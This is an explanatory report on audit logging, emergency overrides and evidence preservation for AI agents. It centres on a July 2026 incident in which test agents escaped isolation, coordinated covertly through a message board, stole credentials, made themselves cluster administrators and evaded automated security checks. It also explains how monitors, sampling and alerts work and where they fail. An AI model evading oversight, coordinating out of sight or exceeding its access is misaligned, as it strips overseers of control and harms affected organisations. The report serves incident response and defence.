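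OpenTelemetry still does not record message content by default, because of the text's size and sensitivity. TrueFoundry confirmed in August 2026 that operators have to opt in. For production systems with heavy traffic or sensitive data, the project recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and recording a reference to it. This is a good arrangement for audit logs too, but the April 2026 copy of the conventions still listed a common format for the references as future work. The default also leaves out the arguments of tool calls, so the log would show that agent B used an ordering tool but not where it ordered.

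Microsoft's toolkit comes closest on permissions, since its basic entry requires the decision and its fuller entry has fields for the approver, the rule and the policy version. But some of its defaults could mislead an investigator. The fuller entry records the outcome as "success" unless someone fills it in. The toolkit must also never delay an agent's work to log it, so events wait in a queue, which holds 1,024 by default and drops the oldest when full. A burst of activity could therefore keep the beginning of an incident out of the log. Kubernetes drops the newest events instead.

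Microsoft also describes a way to gather the records behind a single decision and score their completeness from 0 to 1. The score counts five items, including the agent's identity and the rules that applied. It doesn't count the target or the chain of delegation, so the records of the headset order could score 1 without showing who sold the headsets or who wanted them.

### Following a task from one agent to another

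A trace identifier is a random code that the first harness assigns to a task and that every later participant copies into its own log. In OpenTelemetry, each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a span, a record with a start and an end. When agent A hands the order to B, A's harness also sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. B's harness opens a new span with the same trace identifier and records A's span as its parent. An investigator can later collect every span with that trace identifier and use the parent links to arrange them in a tree, with user 31's request at the root and the order at the end of a branch.

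The other formats link agents less well. Microsoft has fields for the trace and the parent span, but both are optional. Sharif's draft has no trace identifier. When an agent splits its work into parallel branches, each branch gets its own session. The record of the delegation must refer to the new session, but the draft lists no field for this reference. The new session does not link back, because the opening record of every session must leave its parent field empty. Someone with only agent B's log could not tell from the required fields that agent A had given B the task.

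The link is easily lost between organisations. Seller X's server may ignore the incoming trace identifier, or replace it because an outsider could have invented it. Even if the seller keeps it, the buyer's investigator cannot search the seller's logs without the seller's help. The fallback is to match the two sides' records by order number, amount and time, so B's harness should record the order number from the seller's reply. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations in a similar way.

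A trace identifier also covers only the messages that the harness passes on. If one agent leaves a note in a shared folder and another reads it, as happened in July, the writing and the reading end up in separate traces.

Handovers also let an investigator compare two agents' clocks. In Sharif's design, each agent has its own log and clock, an alert goes off if a clock drifts by more than 100 milliseconds, and delegation records serve as the points for aligning the logs. Suppose agent A sends the handover at *a*₁ and receives B's reply at *a*₂ by its own clock, while B's clock shows *b*₁ when the handover arrives and *b*₂ when the reply leaves. No message can arrive before it leaves, so B's clock must be behind A's by at least *a*₁ − *b*₁ and at most *a*₂ − *b*₂.

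If A's log has the times 10:02:40.0 and 10:03:33.0, and B's has 10:02:39.7 and 10:03:32.5, then B's clock is between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds slow. After correcting for this, the investigator can put events from the two logs in order as long as they are more than 0.2 seconds apart. This assumes that neither clock drifted between those times.

### What only the content level can establish

The same purchase looks like this at the two levels:

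| Step | Metadata level | What the content level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User 31 gives agent A a task | 20 headsets, at most £50 each, from an approved supplier |
| Handover | Agent A delegates to agent B | 20 headsets, at most £1,000 in total |
| Search | Agent B searches a catalogue and gets results | Three offers, the cheapest from seller X at £46 each |
| Permission | Spending rule 12 allows the order | The rule compared the total of £920 with a limit of £1,000 |
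| Order | Agent B orders from seller X, who accepts | 20 headsets at £46 each |

At the metadata level, an investigator can tell that agent B placed the order for agent A and user 31, when it did so, and which rule allowed it. If they have the list of approved suppliers, they can also see that the purchase broke company policy. But they cannot tell where the condition about suppliers got lost. User 31 may never have mentioned it, agent A may have left it out of the handover, or agent B may have received it and ignored it.

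The text of the messages shows that user 31 stated the condition, agent A left it out, and agent B followed the instructions it received. The company should therefore change how agent A hands over tasks. Retraining user 31 or replacing agent B would not help. The company should probably also change the spending rule, which did not take the supplier into account.

Fingerprints of the messages would not have helped much. Agent A put the request into its own words, so the fingerprints of the request and the handover would differ whether or not the handover kept the condition. An investigator can use a fingerprint to confirm that a copy of a message is genuine, but first has to find a copy elsewhere.

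Sharif's own worked example has this weakness. An agent screens a payment against a sanctions list and then transfers £500. The records contain the screening result ("clear"), the policy and the amount, but the payee appears only inside fingerprints. An auditor could not confirm from these records alone that the agent screened the person it paid.

An easy partial remedy is to copy a few decisive arguments of each tool into the target field, such as the payee of a transfer or the path of a deleted file. The operator has to choose these arguments in advance, however, and may leave out one that seemed unimportant but later matters.

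### Is the chain of thought good evidence?

Even the content level does not show why agent A left out the condition. The harness may have removed the condition from A's input when compacting the conversation, and a copy of the full input would show whether it did. If the condition was still there, A may have overlooked it or judged it unimportant, and A's chain of thought is the most direct evidence of which one happened.

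The July 2026 attack is a strong reason to keep the agents' chain of thought. Hugging Face had only the agents' actions, and it reached a different conclusion about their motive than Wijk and colleagues, who had read the chain of thought.

The argument against relying on an agent's written reasoning is that it may not have produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues conceded in 2025. Birkholz and colleagues include an entry type for reasoning in their format, but they also list a mismatch between visible and actual reasoning among the problems that such records should help detect. A fluent but false explanation can be worse than none if an investigator accepts it and stops looking for the cause.

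How much weight a chain of thought deserves depends on the claim it is used to support. It is fairly good evidence of intent when the agent writes down a plan and then carries it out. It can also rule out an oversight. If agent A wrote that supplier rules do not matter for small orders, it had not overlooked those rules. The absence of a consideration from the chain of thought is much weaker evidence, because the written reasoning may leave out something that influenced the action. An investigator can check reasons that refer to the outside world. For example, if A wrote that the list of approved suppliers was unavailable, its tool calls will show whether it tried to open the list.

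With the saved input and the exact model version, an investigator can also test an agent's stated reason. Suppose agent A wrote that it had to keep the handover short. The investigator could run the same input a hundred times with the instruction to be brief and a hundred times without it, and count how often the handover omits the condition. A single replay proves little because the model's output varies, but a clear difference between the counts is evidence about the cause that does not depend on A's account. This is another reason to record the model version, which Sharif makes optional and Microsoft leaves out.

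An agent's operator cannot always read its reasoning, because some model providers encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues allow for entries that contain only an encrypted block, and Sharif stores at most a fingerprint of the reasoning. The full text belongs to the forensic level, but the routine record should at least note whether a chain of thought exists, where it is and who can read it. After an incident, the operator may have to ask the provider to keep the text before routine deletion removes it.

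## What should be recorded while people are overriding the agents?

A routine log records what the agents do. In an emergency people start changing the system too, and without a record of their actions, investigators can't use the log to explain what happened to the system. For example, the outside investigators could not tell whether a person caused the mass stop of the attacking agents on July 12. Wijk and colleagues note in a footnote that large parts of two batches of agents, which had started at different times, ended at the same moment. A limit on how long each agent may run is therefore an unlikely cause, since it would have ended the batches at different times. A person, a central control or a fault that hit both batches could still have caused the stop.

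### Eight records of an override

An investigator needs eight kinds of record from the emergency period.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Declaration | Who declared the emergency, when, why and on what authority, and which agents it covers |
| Command | The command exactly as sent, its sender, and the agents it went to |
| Receipt and compliance | When each agent's harness received the command and what it then did, or that no reply came in time |
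| Actions under way | Tool calls that had begun but not finished, and how each one ended |
| Activity after the stop | Anything an agent, or a script it left running, did after the command |
| Responders' actions | Every command a person ran, under which account, on what, and with what result |
| Snapshots | What responders copied before they changed it, when, and what they left uncopied |
| Restoration | Who let which agents run again, when, on what evidence and under what conditions |

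The list of agents in the declaration is easy to get wrong. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of research models behind the attack. On July 29, the company shut down another version from that family, which had been handling little traffic. The log should therefore record both the rule used to select the agents ("every run of this test") and the list it produced, so that an investigator can compare the list with what was running. This will matter more as the tools improve, because OpenAI is developing software to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a badly written filter could miss an agent without anyone noticing.

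The log should also record decisions not to intervene, such as the on-call staff's advice on June 27 to let the test continue. Without a record of who decided and what they knew, an investigator might conclude that nobody had looked.

The log should record each command's exact wording and verified sender. The wording matters because "pause" can mean "finish this step and wait" or "stop now". The sender matters because a "stop" in a transcript may have come from another agent or a timer rather than a person. The agents on the July message board used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage one another. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it was a false alarm, and it is working on software that ends evaluations when nobody responds. If the log records only that a run ended, readers cannot tell whether a person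 or a timer ended it.

### Three agents and one pause command

Suppose a company has three agents that pay invoices, and they have begun to pay some invoices twice. Lee, the duty manager, declares an emergency and sends each agent's harness a pause command, which requires it to start no new tool calls and to confirm within 30 seconds.

| Time | Event | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Lee declares an emergency covering agents 1, 2 and 3 | Incident log |
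| 14:01:29 | Agent 2 sends a payment of £4,300 to the bank | Agent 2's harness |
| 14:01:30 | Lee sends the pause command | Control service |
| 14:01:31 | The harnesses of agents 1 and 2 receive it | Both harnesses |
| 14:01:32 | Agent 1's harness saves its state and confirms the pause | Agent 1's harness |
| 14:01:34 | The bank accepts agent 2's payment | Bank |
| 14:01:35 | Agent 2's harness confirms the pause and reports the payment | Agent 2's harness |
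| 14:02:00 | The time limit passes with no reply from agent 3 | Control service |
| 14:02:12 | The bank accepts a payment of £1,900 from agent 3's account | Bank |
| 14:02:40 | Lee revokes agent 3's key to the bank | Responders' log |
| 14:03:05 | The bank refuses another payment made with the revoked key | Bank |
| 14:04:10 | Singh, an engineer, cancels a scheduled payment through agent 3's account, using a new key | Responders' log |
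| 14:06:00 | Singh starts copying the memory and disk of agent 3's machine, then shuts it down | Responders' log |
| 15:30:00 | The finance director lets agents 1 and 2 resume | Incident log |

According to its harness, Agent 1 complied within two seconds. An investigator should verify this by checking the bank's records for later payments from the agent's account.

The harness's log shows that agent 2 did not disobey Lee's command, because the payment left at 14:01:29, two seconds before the command arrived. Both times come from the same clock, so their order is reliable even if the bank's clock is wrong. With only the bank's records, an investigator could think the agent had disobeyed, since the bank accepted the payment four seconds after Lee sent the command. A log therefore needs to record the start of an action as well as its end. If Lee had killed agent 2's process at 14:01:33 instead,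 the log would contain a payment with no result, and someone would have had to ask the bank whether the money had gone, since killing a process does not recall a payment. For some actions, such as a transfer between two databases, stopping halfway can do more damage than letting the action finish, and the log should say whether the responders stopped the action or let it finish.

Agent 3 may have failed to respond because the command never arrived, because the harness crashed, or because the harness received the command and carried on. The payment at 14:02:12 rules out a complete crash, unless a script was still running without the harness. Singh's copy of the machine shows that the harness lost its connection to the control service at 13:57 and kept working, so the command never arrived. The company should therefore make its harnesses stop when they lose that connection. If Singh had shut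 the machine down without copying it, the company might have spent weeks investigating whether the model had ignored the command.

The recorded times also help the company improve its procedure. Lee revoked the key 40 seconds after the time limit, and the £1,900 payment went out 12 seconds into that gap. Automatic revocation at 14:02:00 would have blocked it.

This assumes that the harness enforces the pause. If Lee had typed "please stop" into the agents' chat window instead, whether they stopped would have depended on how the model responded. A log should record whether a person used a harness control or a chat message, because a failed control is a software fault, while a failure to stop after a message may be evidence about the model's behaviour.

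### Why people's actions need the same detail

The bank's record shows that agent 3's account cancelled a payment at 14:04:10, after Lee had revoked the agent's key. Without a log of Singh's commands, an investigator would reasonably but wrongly infer that agent 3 had obtained a new key and was covering up a duplicate payment.

OpenAI's published timeline has an entry with much the same ambiguity. The entry for 17:11 UTC on July 19 records that agent-created pods and storage volumes in OpenAI's cluster were "deleted and cleanup performed", without naming who did it. Most of the other entries from that day name either agents or responders, and the first to mention responders is 26 minutes later, when they began stopping the test runs. OpenAI may well know who did the cleanup, but readers can't tell from the timeline whether agents removed traces of their own intrusion or people began containment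 earlier than the timeline suggests.

An account name might not have been enough to show who had issued a command. Earlier that afternoon, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from an OpenAI cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. When agents may hold staff credentials, each responder needs a new account that the agents have never been able to reach. Responders should send their commands through a system that records them automatically, since someone trying to stop an attack will not keep careful notes. It is also worth asking them to type a brief reason, because software can't capture that on its own.

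The podcast *Framework* summarises outcome RS.AN-06 in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, under which responders record their investigative and containment steps in logs that nobody can alter. People overriding agents have an additional reason to do this, because their actions may be hard to tell apart from the agents' actions. In an ordinary break-in, responders can often recognise their own work because the attacker uses different tools, but an agent and an engineer may use the same command line, scripts and account within a few seconds of each other.

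Full logging could make responders hesitate, because they may later have to explain every command, so the company should decide in advance who may read these records and for what purpose. But leaving the commands out doesn't protect responders much. In the example, Singh would be unable to prove that she had cancelled the payment for a good reason.

Cars with automated driving offer a precedent for recording who is in control. The United Nations (2020) adopted Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car but can be overridden by the driver at any time. The car logs activations, overrides and transition demands, which are the system's requests for the driver to take over. A UN working group said the main purposes of these recorders were to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, though it accepted that the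 data could also help to establish liability.

A transition demand corresponds to an agent's request for a person to take over. An agent log should record these requests too, especially if nobody answered. But a car has only one driver's seat, while an emergency may involve a dozen responders and hundreds of agents. Control over an agent can also be partial. At 14:02:40, for example, agent 3 lost its access to the bank but could still have sent emails. An agent log therefore has to record control separately for each agent and each tool.

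The word "override" can mislead, because a person can overrule a system for a moment without switching it off. In May 2026 the UK proposed, in *UN R157* (2026), replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction. A log should name the specific action, such as "revoked the key to the bank".

### An override in the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a format that treats people and agents as participants in a shared workspace. Each participant has an identifier that begins with its type, such as "human" or "agent". Participants send messages through a service called the coordinator, which checks the sender's authority, changes the state of the task and adds the message to a log that nobody may edit. The coordinator must do the last two steps together or not at all, so that every change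 of state is logged and no rejected change appears in the log.

In CHAP, a person overrides an agent by editing its output before approving it. The record includes the agent's version, the exact changes, the result, the reviewer, the reason and the time. An optional flag shows whether the person kept the agent's underlying decision. In one example, a law partner reviews a contract that a junior colleague has checked with an AI assistant. The partner raises the limit on liability from 12 to 24 months of fees and sets the flag to false, because the edit changes the decision and not just its wording. A similar flag for emergency takeovers would help investigators tell whether the person completed the agent's plan or replaced it.

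CHAP's emergency commands are in its optional control profile. They can pause, resume or cancel work, take a snapshot, and roll back to an earlier state. A rollback adds a corrective entry and leaves the old entries in place, which is much better for an investigator than deleting abandoned steps, as some harnesses do. For incident response, Shahid and colleagues suggest combining these commands with signed messages and formal handovers between people, which is sensible for an emergency that outlasts a shift.

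The design has some gaps as an emergency log. It records only accepted messages, so an engineer's attempt to pause an agent leaves no entry if the coordinator refuses it for lack of authority. The checklist for implementers suggests keeping such errors "where appropriate", for debugging. In an emergency they can matter a great deal, because a refused command may explain ten minutes of apparent inactivity.

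An accepted pause shows only that the coordinator changed the status of a task. Records from the harness are needed to show whether the agent's process stopped, and records from the bank to show whether a payment was already on its way.

The rule that a change and its log entry must happen together suits routine work, but a strict implementation could block a pause because log storage had failed. An emergency stop should be an exception. The coordinator should carry out the stop, hold the entry wherever it can, and add it to the log later, marked as late.

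CHAP is a public draft, at version 0.2. Two working implementations pass the same tests, but Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that CHAP still needs trials across different industries and levels of risk.

### What the IETF problem statement asks for

Wu (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, says that operators now intervene by killing the agent's process, revoking its keys, suspending its account or blocking its network connection. Wu objects that killing a process saves no state, produces no trace and cannot target one kind of action while leaving others alone. "No trace" is a little strong, since a machine or cluster often logs that a process ended, though it rarely logs who ordered that or why.

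Some agent frameworks can pause a run and wait for a person. Wu objects that the pause is part of the agent's own code, so someone outside the framework has no standard way to trigger it. Wu also says that OpenTelemetry has no way to mark in a trace that a risky step is suspended and waiting for human approval. An investigator who sees a step that lasted 40 minutes therefore can't tell whether the agent was stuck or waiting for approval.

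In the draft, Wu asks for a standard interface through which an authorised person outside the agent's software can intervene and get a guaranteed response. Interventions should range from gentle redirection, through restricting or suspending a task, to hard termination, and the agent's state should survive so that work can resume. Wu also wants continuous monitoring that automatically triggers a proportionate intervention.

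As Agent 3 shows, a response is hard to guarantee because a harness that has lost its connection cannot reply, even if a standard requires it to. The guarantee would have to consist of a time limit and a fallback that works without the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its key at the bank.

Wu's draft is an early problem statement written for telecoms and network operators. It defers the choice of a protocol until people agree on the requirements, and it does not list the fields of an intervention record. CHAP has more of those fields, but Wu's draft is clearer about the need to reach agents that don't cooperate.

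### Containment can destroy evidence

The quickest way to stop an agent is often to destroy the machine it runs on, but this also destroys any evidence stored there. OpenAI faced this trade-off twice in July, and its report describes the steps it took in enough detail to compare them.

On July 5, after responders found that agents had taken over the package service and installed plugins that could run commands, OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It had a rebuilt service online at 01:16 UTC the next day, less than five and a half hours after it opened the incident, according to its timeline. The preserved storage should contain the old service's files, plugins and accounts, but it does not contain running processes or open network connections. Some of those had probably disappeared already, because the service had become unavailable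 late on July 4.

Responders took more drastic action on July 20. In the first hours of that day, they terminated six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI also reimaged the worker machines it knew agents had compromised, replacing their contents with a clean installation, and began to rebuild the whole cluster. OpenAI does not say when it reimaged the machines.

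These steps differ in how much evidence they destroy. Disabling a repository stops its use and can leave its contents for later study. Removing an account may erase details such as its permissions and last use, unless another log has them. Disabling the account would usually stop the agent just as well. Terminating a pod ends its processes and normally discards its memory and temporary files. Reimaging a machine also wipes its disk. OpenAI's report does not mention any copies of the pods or machines made beforehand, so it's unclear how much evidence was lost.

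OpenAI was more careful with the files that agents had stored with an outside provider. Its process was designed to preserve the files and then remove them from public view. The preserved files contained the Hugging Face credentials that first connected the two companies' investigations. If the responders had deleted the files without preserving them, they might have missed the connection that day.

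To preserve evidence that agents could reuse, such as keys or attack code, responders should copy it to a place that no agent can reach and then remove the original. On July 19, agents found key material and code for forging administrator credentials in a part of the package service that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there during the attack, and the new ones used it to become administrators again.

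### Save the most perishable data first

To follow Brezinski and Killalea's rule of collecting the most short-lived evidence first, responders have to know how long each kind lasts. Memory goes when a machine stops, temporary files when the system cleans up, and disks last until someone wipes them. For agents, a practical order might look like this:

1. The model's current input, any reasoning not yet saved, and the processes and network connections on the agent's machine. A stop may erase all of these.
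2. The container's temporary files and scripts, which a reset or termination erases.
3. Messages and files in shared services, where other agents may still be able to change them.
4. Logs that will soon expire, including those of the model provider and other companies.
5. Disks, configurations and the exact model version, as long as someone has blocked their deletion.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun would record the working memory of the AI chips first. In most emergencies, it would be a mistake to delay stopping the agents to do that. A company that already logs the full input and keeps the exact model version can rerun the model many times, and will probably learn more from that than from a copy of the chips' memory. In general, the more short-lived data the harness sends elsewhere as it works, the less responders have to save during an emergency.

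The rule assumes that waiting does little harm. If an agent is sending out customers' data or paying money to a fraudster, spending ten minutes copying its memory allows ten more minutes of harm, so responders should contain the agent first. They can often do this without destroying much evidence. When Lee revoked a key, the change took effect at once and erased nothing on the agent's machine, and Singh then had time to make a copy. Blocking the network or freezing a container's processes can also give responders time, although a harness that loses its connection may shut down and clean up after itself.

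Immediate destruction is justified when the agent can undo the milder steps. OpenAI was close to this situation on July 19. Agents had administrator control of the cluster, could create new administrator credentials, and had set up connections that might expose internal systems to the internet. Revoking one key would have achieved little because the agents could make another, which is a good reason to terminate their pods quickly.

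Urgency is a weaker reason for having no copies. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 on July 19 and terminated the six pods after midnight, more than six hours later. They probably had time to copy at least one pod if they knew about the pods during those hours, but not if they discovered them only minutes before terminating them. A record of when they found each pod would show which happened. The case for copying a machine before reimaging it is even stronger, because responders can usually delay reimaging once they have isolated the machine.

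When responders destroy data without copying it first, they should log what they destroyed, what harm they were trying to prevent and who approved it. An entry such as "terminated pod 4 without a copy, because it was creating administrator accounts" takes a few seconds to write. An investigator can then see that the missing data is a known loss and not a sign of tampering.

Few companies can hold this debate during an attack. The NIST forensics guide by Grance, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) advises readers to consult management and legal counsel before applying its practices, which is another reason to settle the order of steps beforehand. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or stop activity, isolate systems and approve restoration when a model misbehaves.

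### The decision to restore normal operation

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, two days after taking the package service offline. It had removed the shared credentials from new workloads, blocked the weak points it knew of, and restricted the requests agents could make. But agents reached the public internet again early the next day, and by that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI's report doesn't name the person who approved the restart, or say whether that person was among the leaders who didn't know about the first board.

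A restoration record should therefore state what the approver believed had gone wrong, which change addressed each cause, and what was still unexplained. An investigator could then tell whether the approver knew about the message board and accepted the risk, or had never heard of it. Writing the record might also have prompted someone to ask why agents had been creating repositories.

The log should also record the state from which each agent resumed. Suppose the company later restarts agent 3 from Singh's copy. Singh cancelled a payment, but the agent's saved input would still list it as scheduled. If the agent found that the payment had not gone through, it might send it again, which would look like a new fault to an investigator. To prevent this, the harness should add the responders' changes to the agent's input before the restart and log exactly what it added.

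Agents may return to normal operation at different times. In the example, agents 1 and 2 resumed at 15:30 while agent 3 stayed off. After July 20, OpenAI likewise decided to re-enable models workload by workload, with conditions on their network access, prompts and monitoring. The log should record when each agent was restored, and the emergency period should stay open until someone has restored or permanently retired every agent on the list.

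## When should logging step up in an emergency, and what does it then miss?

Logging every agent at the forensic level constantly produces a lot of data, so a company may prefer to log less in routine operation and switch to the forensic level when something goes wrong. But the recorders capture the extra detail only after the switch. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the package service 68 days before the alert of July 19. Raising the level on July 19 would not have recovered anything from those 68 days that OpenAI had not already stored.

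### Switching to the forensic level

Suppose the company whose three agents paid some invoices twice normally keeps metadata for a year and message text for 14 days. Lee's declaration at 14:00 triggers more detailed logging. The control service should log who or what triggered the change and on what grounds, so that an investigator can later see why the records suddenly become more detailed.

The service then has to decide whether to step up logging for a single agent, that agent and its contacts, or the whole system. It can find many contacts through trace identifiers, but agents that communicate through a shared folder have no trace in common. In July the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a list of their known contacts would have been empty. A safer rule also includes every agent that uses the same account or can write to the same service. Japan's AI Safety Institute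 warns that a company unable to tell how far an incident reaches may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. Logging too many agents for a few hours does much less harm, so the service can log more agents than it stops.

The preservation hold should come before raising the logging level, because nobody can undo a deletion job that runs at 14:05, while raising the level five minutes late loses only five minutes of extra detail. The hold should also cover more than the suspected agents, because another agent may have put the duplicate invoices in the queue last week and finished its run. In July, a hold on ExploitGym records alone would have missed the notes that agents wrote on May 12 and 13 during a training run.

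Network logs and other companies' records also need to be protected from deletion. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says that when her firm investigates employees' use of unapproved AI tools, the firewall's records of outbound connections tend to disappear first and are often gone before LevelBlue arrives.

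Once the hold is in place, the logging level can rise. The harness starts saving the model's full input and reasoning, the machines send more telemetry, and responders take the first snapshots. If the harness reads its logging settings only at startup, an agent halfway through a three-day run will stay at the old level, and restarting it could erase the state the investigator needs. The harness should therefore check the required level before every call to the model.

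Every recorder then has to confirm the change. A reply of "level changed" is weak evidence, so the service should send a harmless test event through each recorder and check that its full text reaches the log store. Wityak has often asked companies for logs and heard three days later that they could not find them, or had never stored them but thought they had. The company should practise the switch beforehand so that it doesn't discover such problems during an emergency.

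The raised level also needs an expiry date, or it may stay on for months if nobody remembers to lower it. It could lapse after 24 hours unless a named person renews it, but it should never lapse while the emergency period is still open. The preservation hold should have no timer, because an investigation can go on long after the emergency, and the company may not be free to lift the hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents.

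When the logging level drops again, each recorder should log the time of the change. Otherwise, an investigator who finds chains of thought up to 15:30 and none afterwards may suspect that someone deleted the rest.

### What should trigger the switch?

A person can declare an emergency in a situation that no rule anticipated, and can explain the decision afterwards. But people are slow and can only act on what they understand. On June 27, the responders had to decide whether to stop the evaluation, which would have been disruptive, and they let it continue. If they could have let it continue and recorded it in full, they might well have done so. A company should therefore decide separately whether to raise the logging level and whether to stop the agents, and should require much less evidence for raising the level.

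An automated alert can raise the logging level faster than a person can. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The usual objection to automated alerts is that they raise false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day, of which five deserve investigation, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most five real ones. That is too many to page an engineer about, but if each alert only raised the logging level for one agent for an hour, the false alarms would use some storage and reduce privacy somewhat.

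Agents may also learn to avoid whatever sets off the alert, which would make an automated trigger least reliable against the agents that most need watching. The Next Web reports that, according to the outside investigators, the July agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding humans.

The alert may come from the company that serves the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that customers can have alerts sent to their own software, but that these alerts don't automatically stop the agent. If OpenAI's monitor blocks a request, the customer should stop further actions in that conversation, avoid retrying automatically, and preserve the identifiers and tool calls. To have the same alert also place a hold and raise the logging level, a customer would have to program its software in advance.

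Under a severity rule, the company decides beforehand what response each kind of behaviour requires. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarises their definitions, which use the US government's term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. An "SI control incident" involves significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, and a near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so these fall outside the definition.

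This definition would make a poor trigger for logging. To find out whether a prompt injection caused an action, someone has to read the agent's input, which may be saved only if the forensic level is already on. A rule such as "the agent contacted an address outside its approved list" works better because software can apply it without knowing the cause.

A company can combine these triggers. An alert can raise the logging level immediately for a few agents, and a severity rule can set a minimum level that a tired responder cannot waive. A person can still widen the scope, or declare an emergency when no alert has gone off.

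### OpenAI's escalation plan

In its August 2026 report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and staff should pause any activity they have not cleared within 30 minutes of the alert. A week earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* had described this as an immediate halt, but the report's wording leaves the pause to staff. The notification goal does not limit how long detection takes, because the 30 minutes start when a monitor flags the activity, not when the agent acts.

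OpenAI was also developing triggers based on severity, such as attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of other companies' security controls. The responders' findings on June 27 would have met the coordination trigger, but OpenAI had not yet settled the response to it, so it is unclear whether a pause would have followed. The emergency decisions that OpenAI promised to assign did not include suspending the deletion of records, which is easy to forget in the first hour.

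OpenAI says it has since put much of the monitoring into practice. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four layers. Lightweight probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, and an AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If necessary, an investigating agent goes through the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive workloads, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

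OpenAI steps up its reading of records here, while the amount it records stays the same. The investigating agent can go back to the beginning of a run because the transcript already exists. A company that raises its logging level only after an alert cannot do this. The drawback is that OpenAI has to keep content-level records of every run it may want to investigate.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If OpenAI picks each exchange independently, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of *n* suspicious exchanges is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for a single exchange and about 90% for 45. The sample therefore works well for finding persistent misbehaviour, but it will usually miss a single decisive act.

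In August, OpenAI aimed to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the system covered all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and most workloads of somewhat weaker models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, says the monitoring also covers all internal deployments that use tools.

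The best evidence that the system works comes from a real escape in September, when a model in a training run found a way onto the internet. The Tribune reports that monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, well within the 30-minute goal. However, this is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publicise it.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result, and it is unclear which escape OpenAI counted as the first. According to its August timeline, agents reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8, about 76 hours before they took the first data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI therefore probably counted from a later escape,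 perhaps by an agent that got around the network controls on the night of July 9.

It is harder to tell from outside whether the severity triggers are in force. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September, covers which cases the company will disclose. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* said that signs of misalignment inform decisions about whether to continue a training run. This is looser than the "clear, severity-based thresholds" for training runs that OpenAI promised in August.

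### Retention has to outlast the detection delay

Let *R* be the number of days a company keeps a record, *D* the detection delay, and *H* the time from detection until a preservation hold takes effect. The record survives only if *R* > *D* + *H*. The table shows *D* for four events in OpenAI's timeline, measured from each event to each of the three alerts.

| Event | Days to the alert of June 27 | Days to the alert of July 5 | Days to the alert of July 19 |
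|---|---|---|---|
| April 20: first file known to have come from an agent | 68 | 76 | 90 |
| May 13: other agents find the notes | 45 | 53 | 67 |
| June 26: agents gain administrator access | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| July 8: agents set up the new message board | – | – | 11 |

By the time of an alert on July 19, a company that deleted content after seven days would have lost the beginning of the new message board, which held the best evidence of how the agents found one another. Keeping content for 30 days would have saved the records of June 26 but nothing from May. Even 90 days might not have been enough to save the file of April 20, because the agent wrote it at 07:59 UTC and the 90 days ended at that time on July 19.

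If the company had acted on the June 27 alert, 46 days of retention would have been enough to reach back to May 13. Better detection therefore reduces how long a company must keep its records, but the company can safely shorten the retention period only if it trusts its monitors to detect the next incident too, including kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen before.

The delay *H* can be longer than it looks, because investigators tend to work backwards. Suppose OpenAI had placed a hold only on ExploitGym records on July 19 and realised on July 30 that it also needed the training runs from May. It would have needed 78 days of retention instead of 67. A wide hold on the first day avoids this extra delay and can be narrowed later.

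*R* also differs between levels. If metadata had been kept for a year and content for 14 days, an investigator on July 19 could have learned that an agent wrote a file to the package service on May 12, but not that the file was a note asking other agents for help. The metadata would have looked like ordinary use of an account that OpenAI had given the agents.

### Delays in other 2026 incidents

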